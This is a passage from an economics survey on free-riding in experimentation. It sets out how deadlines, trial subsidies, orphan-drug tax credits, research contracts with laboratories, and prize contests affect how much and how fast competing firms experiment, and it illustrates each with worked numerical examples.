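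His assumption about costs also weakens the case for a deadline. When working faster costs disproportionately more, spreading the work out is cheapest, but a deadline forces the team to do it in less time. In the examples above, firms can work at full speed at no extra cost per firm-year, which overstates the benefit of deadlines. A drug company that doubles the pace of recruitment for a trial probably pays more than double.

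### Will the deadline hold?

Everything above assumes that trials stop at the deadline. The thirteen-month deadline is easy to keep if all five firms have worked at full speed without a success, because the belief is then 1/4 and none of them wants to continue. But if one firm has sat out the whole period, the belief is still 0.29, and all five would gain by carrying on, including the one that did nothing. A firm that foresees this extension can safely sit out. The deadline therefore prevents free-riding only if the firms can commit to stopping when they would all rather continue, and punishment has the same weakness. The shared project's deadline is even harder to keep, since it falls at a belief of 0.31 even when nobody has slacked.

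Zhang (2015), in *Deadlines in Product Development*, finds the same temptation in a firm that sets deadlines for an employee. If the firm can't commit to a deadline, it will extend any project still worth continuing. Some companies find ways to commit. At Ericsson Radio, a project manager said of work due by Friday that "we did not accept anything else". When Adobe was preparing Creative Suite 3, the developer of Device Central learned that this component was behind schedule and would be dropped from the launch. LEGO publishes the dates of its development reviews in company guidelines, which are laborious to change.

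In these cases a single company controls the schedule, and at Adobe many other products depended on the date. Five competing firms have no common boss to set a deadline, and a regulator or funder that set one would face the same good reasons to extend it. Even inside companies, deadlines often slip. Zhang cites a survey of 8,000 software projects in which more than 80% missed theirs. In her own survey of 105 people in product development, hard deadlines were fairly common, and respondents tended to agree that some products were still worth continuing at the deadline.

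A penalty for lateness is easier to enforce than a ban on continuing. Lewis and Bajari (2014) studied highway contracts in Minnesota that combine deadlines with late penalties, and found that contractors adjusted their effort when the work went unexpectedly well or badly. But a penalty still lets firms continue past the deadline if they pay. If it is low enough that other firms would pay it and finish the work, a firm can still leave the work to them.

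Georgiadis proposes a self-enforcing deadline. In his model, a team works towards a known target and collects its reward only after checking that it has reached the target. The members agree to check once, at the date when an efficient team would finish, and then not again for a long time. If they haven't finished by the first check, they face a long wait for the reward, so everyone works to finish by then and nobody has to forbid work afterwards. The members still have to resist checking early, which might be easier than abandoning a promising project. The idea has no obvious counterpart for the five firms, because a success on the risky option shows up in a firm's income immediately.

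## Subsidies and public cost-sharing for trials

When news is conclusive, punishment and deadlines can speed the five firms up, but neither can keep them experimenting below a belief of 1/4, because a trial there costs a firm more than it brings in. Money can close that gap. If somebody pays a firm what its trial is worth to the other four, the firm will weigh the trial as the planner does. Economists call this a corrective subsidy, or a Pigouvian one after the economist Arthur Pigou. (Where trials endanger others, the same logic calls for a tax.)

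### The size of the payment

At the efficient stopping belief of 1/12, a firm-year of trials costs a firm 5/6 and brings it 1/6, leaving it 2/3 short. The trials also bring 1/6 to each of the other four firms, a total equal to that shortfall. With a flat payment of σ per firm-year, a lone firm continues until 2*p* + σ = 1 − 2*p*, so it stops at a belief of (1 − σ)/4. A payment of 2/3 therefore makes it stop at the efficient belief of 1/12.

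So the subsidy corrects the amount of experimentation but only partly corrects its speed, because it lowers the cost of a firm's own trials while other firms' results remain free. With the payment, a trial costs a firm 1/3 − 2*p*. Above a belief of 1/6 this cost is negative, so every firm runs trials at full capacity because they pay better than the safe option. Below 1/6 trials are costly again, and the incentive to free-ride returns. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium with the subsidy, firms run at full capacity down to a belief of 0.16, at about 4% of capacity at 0.12 and at less than 1% at 0.10. Five firms at full capacity would take six and a half months to get from 0.16 to 0.10, while the subsidized firms take about eighteen years.

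The slowdown does little harm here because the option is probably bad by the time it happens. After deducting the cost of the subsidy, each firm earns the equivalent of about 1.35 a year, compared with the efficient 1.36. But the payer overpays to get fast experimentation at high beliefs. At a belief of 1/2, a trial costs a firm nothing, yet the payer still pays 2/3.

A more exact subsidy would vary with the belief. If everyone behaves efficiently, a trial is worth 0.29 to the other four firms at a belief of 1/2, 0.36 at 0.40 and 0.67 at 1/12. If the subsidy matches these values and the firms finance it in equal shares, whatever each of them does, then experimenting at full capacity until the belief falls to 1/12 is an equilibrium. But the payer must know the belief at every moment, and firms usually know much more about their projects than a ministry does.

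### Three kinds of support

Besanko, Tong and Wu (2017), in *Subsidizing Research Programs with "If" and "When" Uncertainty*, ask what a government can do when it does not know how optimistic firms are. In their model, which builds on that of Keller and colleagues, several firms look for a breakthrough that may be impossible. All of them see it if it comes, and each loses confidence the longer it doesn't. The firm that succeeds gains the most, but its rivals also gain by imitating it, and customers benefit too. A firm acting alone ignores these benefits to others.

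Suppose full-time research costs a firm 0.5 a year and a feasible project succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per firm-year. A success is worth 10 to the firm that achieves it, 5 to each of its four rivals and 20 to customers, or 50 in total. Without support, the firms give up when they think the probability that the project is feasible has fallen to 1/4. It would be efficient to continue until that probability falls to 1/20.

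The government can offer a matching subsidy, which refunds a fixed share of whatever the firm spends on research. It can offer earmarked money, which refunds only the cost of a required minimum of research. Or it can give an unrestricted grant, a yearly sum that the firm can spend however it likes and that continues until somebody makes the breakthrough.

Only matching leads a lone firm to keep spending its own money on research for longer. A match of one half lowers its stopping belief from 1/4 to 1/8. An unrestricted grant of 0.5 a year, enough to cover all of the firm's research, raises it to 1/2, because the grant ends when the firm succeeds, so winning a prize of 10 means losing an income worth 5 today. Earmarked money has a similar effect. If the government requires the firm to do research at a fifth of full capacity and refunds the cost, the firm stops spending its own money at a belief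 of 0.35, because the required minimum already gives it a free chance at the prize.

With several firms, the same flaw becomes useful because a rival's breakthrough also ends the grant. In the example, the breakthrough brings a firm 5 through imitation but takes away a grant worth 5, so the firm gains nothing by waiting for a rival to succeed. Matching cannot remove the gain from waiting. With an 80% match and no grant, the five firms stop at the right belief, 1/20, but at a belief of 0.08 each works at only about 9% of capacity.

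Besanko and colleagues prove that if public money has no cost beyond the transfer itself, a match combined with an unrestricted grant makes the firms behave efficiently, whatever they believe at the start. Here the grant is 0.5 a year, which halves what a firm gains by winning, so the match has to rise from 80% to 90%. The result is attractive because the government never needs to learn the firms' belief.

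This is an expensive way to buy research, though. Each firm receives 0.95 a year while it does research that costs 0.5. If the project turns out to be impossible, the five firms give up but keep collecting their grants forever. On the day they quit, those grants are worth a combined 25, half of what a success would have been worth to everyone.

### When public money is expensive

Raising taxes does some damage to the economy, so government spending costs society more than the amount spent. When Besanko and colleagues include this cost, the best policy depends on how likely firms initially think it is that the project is feasible. Firms that are certain it is feasible will do the research without a subsidy, so the best subsidy for them is zero, while doubtful firms need a subsidy.

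Besanko and colleagues then let the government choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as max-min. Grants and earmarked money fail this test because, in the worst case, the firms know the project is hopeless and take the money anyway. A matching subsidy costs nothing in that case, since firms that do no research get no refund.

Every matching rate from zero (no subsidy) up to a certain maximum satisfies the rule. Besanko and colleagues choose the maximum by adding a preference for avoiding too little research, but the slowdown remains even at that rate.

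Their remedy is to let the firms form a research consortium that jointly decides how much each member works. The consortium already takes into account the gains that each firm's work brings its rivals, so the subsidy only has to make up for the gains that go to customers. The table applies their formulas to the example. In the last two rows, every 1 that the government pays out costs society an extra 0.3.

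| Arrangement | Matching rate | Yearly grant per firm | Stopping belief | Full speed until then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms, no support | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | No |
| Competing firms, costless public money | 90% | 0.5 | 0.050 | Yes |
| Consortium, costless public money | 40% | 0 | 0.050 | Yes |
| Competing firms, costly public money | 75% | 0 | 0.061 | No |
| Consortium, costly public money | 34% | 0 | 0.055 | Yes |

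When public money is costly to raise, the consortium needs less than half the matching rate, continues for longer and doesn't slow down. The whole advantage depends on the assumption that the members keep their agreement and don't also use it to raise prices.

The model allows only payments that stay constant over time, so it excludes subsidies that expire. Besanko and colleagues conjecture that a deadline would strengthen incentives but would not be enough by itself, because firms would still ignore their customers' gains.

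### What the payer has to know

All of these schemes assume that the payer can tell whether a trial took place. Suppose one of the five firms in the running example collects 2/3 a year for trials but secretly uses the safe option. It earns 1.67 a year. It never reports a success, but neither would an honest firm with a bad option. The other four firms think they have seen another failed trial and become more pessimistic, even though no trial took place.

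The payer must also know roughly what a trial is worth to others, and paying too much and paying too little aren't equally harmful. A payment of 0.5 instead of 2/3 makes the firms stop after 9.7 firm-years instead of 12. A payment of 1 covers the whole cost of a trial, so the firms never stop. The right payment also depends on the number of beneficiaries, and with three firms it would be 1/2.

Estimates of the value to others are crude. Oxford Brookes University's *Understanding the Return on Investment of Innovate UK* (2023) reports that grants from Innovate UK, the British innovation agency, produced £6.21 of added value for every £1 spent between 2008 and 2019, about two fifths of it outside the funded firms. That figure is an average over very different projects, whereas a subsidy should reflect the value of the next trial.

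Finally, the payer wants to avoid funding trials that firms would have run anyway. With the flat payment of 2/3, the five firms run about 8.3 firm-years of trials on average before they succeed or give up. They would eventually have run about 4.4 of those firm-years without the payment, so more than half of the money at most speeds up trials that would have happened anyway.

### The American orphan drug credit

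The best-studied scheme of this kind is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which let companies take half the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases off their tax bill. This was a matching subsidy, but Congress meant it to make up for small markets, not free-riding. Researchers can therefore use it to study whether cost-sharing leads to more trials and what other effects it has, but not whether it stops firms from waiting for each other to run them.

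Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, compared rare diseases with uncommon ones that didn't qualify, before and after the Orphan Drug Act. He estimated that the Act raised the yearly number of new trials for long-recognized rare diseases by 68%. The increase lasted for the more common of these diseases but was limited to the first few years for the rarest, probably because companies tested the drugs they already had and then ran out. A tax credit lowers costs but doesn't raise revenue, so it does little for diseases where trials would be unprofitable even at half the cost.

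The Act also led companies to split larger diseases into pieces small enough to qualify for the credit, which applied to diseases with fewer than 200,000 American patients. Yin found many more trials for subdivisions of diseases just above the limit, while companies seldom subdivided diseases that already qualified. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the size of the approved patient groups could explain. He estimates that about a quarter of the trials generated by the Act were for artificial subdivisions, and that at least 10% were relabeled trials that companies would have run without the credit. The regulator could check that a trial took place but not which patients the company really intended the drug for.

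The 68% may not be the effect of the credit alone. The Act also gave seven years of market exclusivity and grants to researchers, and *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy* (Crosby, Rajadurai and colleagues, 2022) treats Yin's estimate as the effect of the whole package. (Yin thinks that the exclusivity mattered little for drugs that already had patents.) The review covers 43 government schemes to increase clinical trials. Only 25 had data on trial numbers or spending, and all 25 showed an increase. That looks suspiciously consistent, and most of the studies were simple before-and-after comparisons with a moderate or high risk of bias.

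In 2017 Congress halved the orphan drug tax credit to 25%. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quoted an estimate at the time that this would save $32.5 billion over ten years. Evidence on the cut's effects is limited so far, though it should have been a good test of the credit on its own. A master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction* (Yang 2022), links the cut to fewer drug candidates in development.

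Grants that officials award project by project should be harder to game. Innovate UK's *Annex* (2026) to the evaluation of its Smart Grants compares small firms that won grants with applicants that were turned down. It found that the grants raised firms' R&D activity by 7.1% on average, but some of the difference may have existed already, since Innovate UK presumably picked the more promising firms. Randomizing awards among similar applicants would settle this, but Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024) found that evaluators of research funding use randomized trials less often than before-and-after comparisons with unfunded firms.

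### Repaying part of the cost on approval

A drug regulator is better placed than a tax office to verify trials, because it has to examine them anyway. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) builds a subsidy into the approval process. A company runs trials one after another and can quit at any point. The regulator checks the accumulated evidence after each trial and approves the drug as soon as the evidence is strong enough, under a rule that limits the chance of approving an inadequate drug to 5%. If it approves the drug, it also repays a fixed share of the company's trial spending.

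As the repaid share rises, the company's plan stays the same over a range of values and then changes abruptly. Within a range, a larger share costs more without changing the plan, so the regulator should always choose the smallest share that triggers a given plan. This rule makes precise the idea of not paying for trials that would have happened anyway.

Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated an antibiotic with expected sales of $240 million and a value to society of $2 billion. The company could run up to four trials of up to 200 patients each. Four full trials would cost about $248 million, more than the expected sales. The best subsidy repaid only 10.8% of trial costs. Compared with no subsidy, it lowered the probability that the company would quit by about 22% and raised the benefit to society by about 5.5%.

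The sequence of trials mattered much more. The gain exceeded 35% compared with a process that allowed one large trial with the best possible subsidy. Letting a company stop early or continue after a promising result seems to be worth more than the subsidy, at least with these numbers.

The simulation has a single company, so nobody free-rides. Repayment on approval would also work less well among the five firms, because it pays nothing for failed trials, and a firm's neighbours learn mostly from those. The regulator must also know the company's expected sales, which Artola Velasco and colleagues list as a limitation.

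### How large the budget must be

A payer has to be able to honour every offer it makes, including those that nobody takes up. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (Brandl, Huang and Jain, 2026) shows that the total offered can far exceed the total paid out. In its model, people choose one after another between two actions. Each has some private evidence about which action is right and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. Once most people have chosen the same action, later ones usually follow the crowd unless their own evidence against it is very strong, so their choices reveal little about that evidence. A planner can counter this by paying people to choose the unpopular action.

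Brandl and colleagues call learning efficient if the expected number of wrong choices is finite, even when infinitely many people choose in turn. When strong private evidence is rare, people don't learn efficiently on their own, and a planner with a finite budget for subsidies can't make them do so. Each person who follows the crowd despite a subsidy for going against it makes the popular action look even better, so the next subsidy must be larger. The planner has to offer, infinitely often, subsidies close to the full value of choosing correctly.

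The planner can keep its actual payments as small as it likes by offering a subsidy only when the crowd is very confident, because then only the rare person with strong evidence to the contrary accepts. The offer is useful mainly because people who turn it down and follow the crowd now reveal more about what they know.

Subsidizing the five firms would cost more than the scheme in Brandl and colleagues, where a planner gets people to reveal evidence they already have. A trial subsidy pays firms to produce evidence, and every firm that runs a trial receives it. At 2/3 per firm-year, the subsidy costs about 5.5 on average in the running example, and the payer can't reduce this by making offers that firms will refuse.

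## Contracts that pay an agent to experiment

A subsidy pays for trials that somebody can check. The five firms could instead set up an industry body that hires a laboratory to run the trials and shares the results with all of them. No firm then has to go first, but the firms still have to agree on who pays for the body, which is itself a free-riding problem. The contract with the laboratory adds a new difficulty, because the body usually can't see how hard the laboratory works, and a failed trial looks much like one that never took place.

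### What a laboratory gains by waiting

In the shared project from the discussion of deadlines, full-time work costs 0.5 a year, a good project succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a success is worth 10 to each of the five firms, or 50 to the body. It is efficient to continue until the belief that the project is good falls to 1/20, which happens after a single laboratory has worked for 14.7 years without a success.

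If the body pays the laboratory 0.5 a year for its time, the laboratory can take the money and do nothing, like the firm that collected a subsidy for trials it never ran.

Paying only for success avoids this, because an idle laboratory never succeeds. To cover the cost of work, the bonus has to be at least 2.5/*p*, which is 5 when *p* is 1/2 and 5.6 after a year of failures. Suppose the body offers exactly this amount at each moment, so that an honest laboratory breaks even. If a laboratory secretly idles for the first year, it still believes the project has an even chance, but the body thinks a year of trials has failed, puts the chance at 0.45 and offers 5.6. The laboratory now expects to earn about 0.56 a year from work that costs 0.5, and it stays more optimistic than the body for the rest of the contract. So it waits, and the body has to pay extra, which economists call a rent, to make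 it start on time.

The rent disappears if the laboratory can buy the project. It would pay the body 13.7 at the start, which is the project's expected value when one laboratory works on it. It would then receive 50 for a success, and because that is the success's full value, it would work exactly as long as it should. But it may not have 13.7, and the body can't set the right price if it doesn't know how good the laboratory is.

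### A laboratory without money

Moroni (2022), in *Experimentation in organizations*, works out the cheapest contract for agents who can receive money but never owe any. In the simplest case, with a single laboratory and no discounting, the body offers the same bonus whenever success comes, so the laboratory gains nothing by waiting. The bonus has to be high enough to keep the laboratory working on the last day. If work ends at a belief of *p*, the bonus is 2.5/*p*.

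Going down to 1/20 would therefore cost a bonus of 50, and the body would keep nothing. Stopping a little earlier loses trials that were barely worth running and lowers the bonus for every earlier success. Moroni proves that with *n* identical agents the body should buy only a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the efficient amount of work, which is half for a single laboratory. The fraction is the same with discounting. The table applies her formulas to the example at the usual discount rate of 0.1, ignoring the cost of recruitment.

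| | One laboratory | Five laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient amount of work before giving up (firm-years) | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Work under the best contract (firm-years) | 7.4 | 12.3 |
| Belief when work ends | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Bonus for a success on the first day | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Bonus for a success on the last day | 13.4 | 31.6 |
| Value to the laboratories together | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Value to the body | 11.4 | 16.7 |
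| Value to the body if it could see the work | 13.7 | 17.6 |

If the body insisted on the efficient 14.7 years from a single laboratory, its own value would fall from 11.4 to 7.2.

Competition between laboratories reduces what the body must pay to keep them working, because only the laboratory that succeeds collects the bonus and one that waits may lose it to a rival. The five firms themselves would be worse contractors in this respect, because each would gain 10 from anybody's success and the body would have to compensate it for giving up the option of waiting.

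Outside laboratories can free-ride on one another when a project has two steps, such as finding a promising compound and then turning it into a drug. Once any laboratory finishes the first step, all of them can start the second, which pays a rent. A laboratory can therefore idle through the first step and still profit from the second. Moroni calls the extra pay that prevents this a public good rent.

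The body can reduce this rent by treating identical laboratories differently. It gives those that didn't solve the first step less time on the second, which makes waiting less attractive. The one that did solve it gets a longer assignment instead of a bonus, because the extra time produces useful work as well as income for the laboratory. The body may also divide the first step unequally. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimentation in Organizations* (Moroni 2014), gives conditions under which some agents should sit idle until the others have completed the first step. If the project has only one step, identical agents get identical contracts.

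### A laboratory that knows its own ability

In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) let the agent have money but hide the agent's ability from the payer (adverse selection), as well as the agent's effort (moral hazard). They show that neither problem does any harm on its own.

Suppose, for example, that a success is worth 100 to the body, the project has an even chance of being good, each period of work costs 10, and there is no discounting. If the project is good, an able laboratory succeeds in a given period with probability 0.4 and a less able one with probability 0.3. The able laboratory should try for up to three periods. The less able one should try for up to two, because a third period, after two failures, would bring an expected 9.9 and cost 10.

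If the body knows the laboratory's ability but can't see its effort, it sells the project for 14.4 to an able laboratory or 7.0 to a less able one. If it can see the laboratory's effort but doesn't know its ability, it pays 10 for each period of work, and no laboratory gains by misstating its ability. Both arrangements are efficient, and the body keeps the whole surplus.

When the body can observe neither, the sale fails because an able laboratory can claim to be less able and pay 7.0 for a project worth 14.0 to it, even with only two periods to work on it. The body can make this claim less profitable by offering the less able laboratory a smaller bonus, just large enough to keep it working. That bonus is 81.0 in a second period, because the belief has fallen to 0.41 by then, while 66.7 is enough in a one-period contract. In the two-period contract, the body also charges a fee of 2.1, which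 leaves the less able laboratory with no profit.

| Contract for the less able laboratory | Bonus | Value of its work | Profit the body must leave an able laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods (efficient) | 81.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| One period | 66.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| None | – | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the second period loses 2.0 if the laboratory is less able and saves 2.4 if the laboratory is able. The body therefore makes the cut when it thinks the chance of an able laboratory is above 45%. If that chance is above 60%, the body does better by not hiring the less able laboratory at all.

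With even odds, the body offers two contracts. The laboratory can pay 11.1 now and receive 100 for a success within three periods, or pay nothing and receive 66.7 for a success in the first period only. The able laboratory expects 3.3 from either contract, so it is willing to take the longer one. The less able laboratory would lose 4.1 on the longer contract, so it takes the short one and stops a period too early.

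Halac and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The able agent works for the efficient time, and the less able agent works no longer than is efficient. The body can always deter the less able agent from taking the able agent's contract by raising the stakes, since the less able agent is more likely to fail. It can't use the same method to keep the able agent from taking the less able agent's contract, because an able agent can imitate a less able one by working only part of the time.

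The pattern also depends on learning. If everybody knew the project was good, any less able agent the body hired would work for the efficient time. With learning, the last efficient trials are worth almost nothing, so cutting them loses little.

The same contract can take the form of an advance that the payer claws back. In the one-period contract, the body could pay the laboratory 66.7 at the start and demand all of it back after a failure, and both sides would end up with the same money as under the bonus version, whatever the outcome. Halac and colleagues compare this to a publisher's advance, which an author may have to return if the book never arrives. The bonus version is like contract farming, in which a company sells seed to a farmer and promises to buy the crop at prices fixed beforehand. Its practical advantage is that the agent never wants to quit partway through, whereas an agent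 who expects only penalties does.

With discounting, the bonus has to rise over time. If payoffs are discounted by 10% per period, the two-period contract pays 79.5 for a success in the first period and 81.0 in the second. A larger early bonus would only add to what an able laboratory could earn by posing as a less able one. As a possible application, Halac and colleagues discuss a field experiment in Zambia that paid farmers once, for trees still alive after a year. Of the farmers who had paid something for their trees, 35% had none left by then. Halac and colleagues suggest that repeated rewards tied to the time of success would get more farmers to follow through, which field experiments could test.

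A better pool of laboratories can lead to fewer discoveries. In the example, raising the chance that a laboratory is able from 45% to 46% leads the funding body to cut the second period, and the average probability of success drops from 32% to 26%. A funder's success rate is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the laboratories it funds.

If the laboratory can't pay anything either, both types tend to stop too early. *Clarifications for "Optimal Contracts for Experimentation"* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) adds that the less able type then earns a rent only if its contract lasts more than one period, because with a single period there is nothing to wait for.

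### When the agent can fall back on a known method

So far, the laboratory either works on the new project or does nothing. But in the running example, a firm that doesn't experiment earns a steady income from the safe option, and a payer who sees only results may mistake that income for a sign of good work.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, studies a worker who can shirk, use a known method or try a new one in each of two periods. Suppose the known method succeeds 50% of the time. The new one is less likely to succeed at first, but after one success the worker would expect it to succeed 75% of the time. By Manso's formula, the new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least 40%, because the worker can return to the known method after a failure.

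Ordinary performance pay, with low pay and perhaps dismissal after a failure, can push the worker towards the known method. The contract that gets the new method tried tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for success at the end. Somebody who fails and then succeeds earns more than somebody who succeeds and then fails. Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which such pay led to more innovation, and a study of scientific funding that found the same for funders who tolerate early failure and wait longer before judging results. (Paying outsiders to report failures is a different matter, because the payer then buys the information itself.)

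### Findings that only the agent sees

Researchers often find promising evidence, such as a reading under the microscope, before they succeed. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026), the agent may come across such a finding, which only the agent sees. It proves that the project is good but earns nothing by itself.

If the payer could see the finding too, it would pay a smaller bonus. With the numbers of the shared project, a laboratory that is certain the project is good will work for a bonus of 2.5, while one that is still unsure needs several times as much. So a laboratory with a private finding keeps it secret and goes on working for the larger bonus. Li proves that the payer can do no better than to announce a schedule of bonuses at the start and ignore reports when setting pay. The bonuses rise during a research stage and then drop to the low level, at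 which only a laboratory with a finding keeps working.

The bonuses rise partly because work can lead to a finding as well as a success. A laboratory that makes a finding early can benefit from the high bonuses for the rest of the research stage. This prospect helps motivate it at first but shrinks as the stage runs out, so the bonus has to rise to replace the lost motivation.

Being able to prove a finding doesn't help, because the laboratory can still hide it. More informative research can even leave both sides worse off. When findings are common, a period without one is worse news, so the laboratory is more tempted to avoid that news by idling.

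Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which requires yearly progress reports and uses them to decide whether to continue a grant. The NIH generally sets each year's amount in advance. Such a schedule also has an advantage for the free-riding problem, because a laboratory's pay doesn't fall when it reports a finding that others could use.

### Successes that are not real

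*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where a success may be luck, whereas in the running example a success proves that the option is good. An engineer decides whether to test a new website feature, and the firm launches it if the test result is good enough. The engineer knows more than the firm about how good the feature is likely to be.

A bonus for every launch encourages engineers to run pointless tests. At a common significance threshold, a worthless feature passes its test 2.5% of the time. If a test costs the engineer 2, any bonus above 80 makes it profitable to test features she knows are worthless.

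The alternative is to give the engineer a share of the feature's long-run value. Suppose a test costs her 2 and the firm 8, and she receives 20% of the value of whatever the firm launches, including losses. She then bears a fifth of both the costs and the value, so she wants to run a test exactly when it is worth running for her and the firm combined. The firm keeps 80% of the surplus whatever she knows, so proportional sharing guarantees it a fixed fraction of the best outcome.

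The guarantee holds only if the engineer can bear her share of the losses. Suppose a feature is equally likely to be worth 100 or to do 400 of damage. It passes the test half the time if it is valuable and 10% of the time if it is harmful. If the firm launches the feature only when it passes, the expected value is 5 before subtracting the test's cost of 10. With a 20% share of the gains, losses and testing cost, the engineer expects to lose 1 and doesn't run the test. If the firm can't charge her more than 20 for a harmful launch, she expects to gain 2 and runs it.

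Liu and colleagues find that the best contract then depends on how tight the limit is and what the firm expects a typical feature to be worth. Under some limits, every contract with a positive guarantee needs a launch bonus. When features are typically worth nothing, a pure launch bonus is best no matter how loose the limit is. If the engineer's private knowledge can take almost any form, a contract of this kind can guarantee the firm a positive fraction only for experiments that are clearly profitable. The model leaves out the harm that a false success does to other firms that rely on the result, so the case against paying per launch is stronger for the five firms.

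### Will the payer keep its promises?

Halac and colleagues, Moroni, and Li all assume that the payer sticks to the contract. Such a contract is as hard to keep to as a deadline, because it usually stops work that is still worth doing. When the single laboratory's contract runs out after 7.4 years, another year of work would cost 0.5 and bring the five firms 1.9. In the two-period example, once the less able laboratory has failed in its only period, a second period would cost 10 and bring 12.4. If the body offers it anyway, able laboratories will again pose as less able ones.

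Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, study a funder who pays for experiments but can't see what the agent does or commit to anything in the future. The more the agent expects to earn after a failure, the more it costs to motivate it today. The efficient equilibria start with a period of maximum experimentation and then switch to the worst equilibrium still available, which lowers what the agent expects to earn after a failure. The switch works roughly like a promise to stop, and it is believable because neither side gains by departing from it alone. As with the firms' punishments, the two sides might still prefer to renegotiate.

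Hege and Bergemann (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, find that funding stops too early whether or not investors can see how an entrepreneur uses their money. Investors who can see are hurt by their inability to commit, and they release money more and more slowly. Those who can't see have to pay the entrepreneur rents, and they release money faster over time. In this article and an earlier one from 1998, the entrepreneur can divert the money to private use, which makes incentives more expensive than in Moroni's model, where agents only supply effort.

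Real funders make only limited commitments. According to Li, a first NIH award lists the amounts for later years but makes them "subject to the availability of funds and satisfactory progress of the project". In fiscal year 2026, NIH said it would generally fund continuing grants at the committed amounts. Biotech alliances commonly finance research in stages.

The effect of the risk that the money will run out depends on what the payer wants from the agent. If the payer wants to prevent delay, the risk may help, since it acts like impatience, and Moroni finds that impatient agents need smaller bonuses. If the payer wants the agent to leave a known method for a new one, the risk does harm. In Manso's model, the worker accepts an early failure only because he trusts the payer to keep him on and reward him later, and Manso finds that the payer's commitment is essential in this case.

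One arrangement needs neither payments nor commitment. In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016), the agent values successes more than the principal does, as a scientist might value discoveries more than the funder does, so he wants to experiment for longer. He also has private information about how promising the option is. The principal can see the trials and their results. The principal's best rule is to keep a running estimate, based on the public results, of the chance that the option is good, and to stop the trials when the estimate falls to a cutoff. Until then the agent may do as he likes. Pessimistic agents stop by themselves before reaching the cutoff, somewhat later than the principal would want. The cutoff stops the most optimistic agents too soon.

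The rule is time-consistent, meaning the principal still wants to follow it when the cutoff arrives. This suggests that the five firms could hand the trials to an enthusiast, who would not want to wait for others, and decide only when to stop. Giving one of the five firms that role won't work, because a free-riding firm wants to experiment less than the group does and would stop early even if allowed to continue.

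## Prizes for success

A prize is a sum of money that a payer announces in advance and gives to whoever succeeds. A subsidy, by contrast, pays for attempts, and a contract goes to a laboratory chosen beforehand. Like a laboratory's bonus for success, a prize pays nothing for idleness. Because anyone can compete, the payer also doesn't have to guess who is capable. The contestants carry the risk, since they pay for their own work and get nothing back if they fail. Columbia Business School gives the example of Netflix, which in 2006 offered $1 million for an algorithm that would improve its movie recommendations by 10%. A team won the prize in 2009.

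In the running example with five firms, the right prize is 40, by the same reasoning that gave the right subsidy. A success is worth 10 to every firm, so the firm that achieves it creates 40 for the other four. If an outsider pays 40 to the first firm that succeeds, a year of trials near the point of giving up brings a firm 0.2*p* × 50 = 10*p* and costs it 1 − 2*p*. The planner makes the same comparison, so the firms continue until the belief falls to 1/12. The prize also corrects most of the loss of speed, because a firm that waits may lose the 40 to a rival. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, the firms work at full capacity until the belief falls to about 0.10, compared with 0.16 under the flat subsidy.

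However, the payer expects to spend about 18 on the prize, compared with 5.5 on the subsidy, because it pays the full 40 even for a success in the first month, which the firms would have achieved without help. Many payers can't offer that much, and for them the rules of the contest matter more.

### Sharing the prize and hiding the results

In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) study how best to use a fixed prize when nobody knows whether the project is feasible. The contestants care only about the prize, and the payer needs only one success. The payer decides how to divide the prize among those who succeed and whether to announce successes as they happen or only at the end.

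A contestant keeps working as long as the expected reward covers the cost. The expected reward depends on the share of the prize that a success will bring, which is largest if the first to succeed takes everything, and on the contestant's belief that the project is feasible. That belief falls when the contestant learns that the others have failed too, so hiding the others' results keeps the contestant more hopeful.

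Suppose there are two contestants, two periods and a prize of 1. The project has an even chance of being feasible. If it is, a period of work succeeds with probability 1/2, and work costs 0.102 a period.

The most obvious contest gives the prize to the first success, which the payer announces immediately. Contestants who succeed in the same period split the prize, so a success is worth 0.75 on average if the rival is also working. Work in the first period is therefore worth 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and both contestants work. If both fail, their belief that the project is feasible falls to 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 0.2. A second attempt is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.075 if the rival also tries, and 0.10 if the rival doesn't. Neither amount covers the cost, so both quit. If the project is feasible, the payer gets a success with probability 75%.

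The payer could instead say nothing until the end and then divide the prize equally among all who have succeeded. A contestant who has failed once knows only about that failure, and so puts the chance that the project is feasible at 1/3 and the chance that the rival has already succeeded at 1/6. If the rival has succeeded, the project is certainly feasible and a second attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the rival has failed too, the attempt is worth 0.075, as before. The average is 0.104, just enough to cover the cost, so both contestants try again. The payer then gets a feasible project with probability 94%, since all four attempts would have to fail for the contestants to miss it.

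The table gives the value of a second attempt under each combination of rules, for a contestant who has failed once and has not heard of any success.

| | Successes announced | Successes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First success takes all | 0.075 | 0.063 |
| Equal shares | 0.075 | 0.104 |

Hiding successes without sharing the prize makes matters worse, because the contestant's extra hope comes from the possibility that the rival has succeeded, in which case the prize has already gone. Sharing the prize without hiding successes changes nothing after two failures, which is when the payer needs more work. After one contestant succeeds, the other now keeps working to earn half the prize, although the payer has no use for a second success. Sharing also brings back free-riding, because a contestant who secretly sits out the first period and watches the rival can expect 0.086, compared with 0.073 from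 starting immediately.

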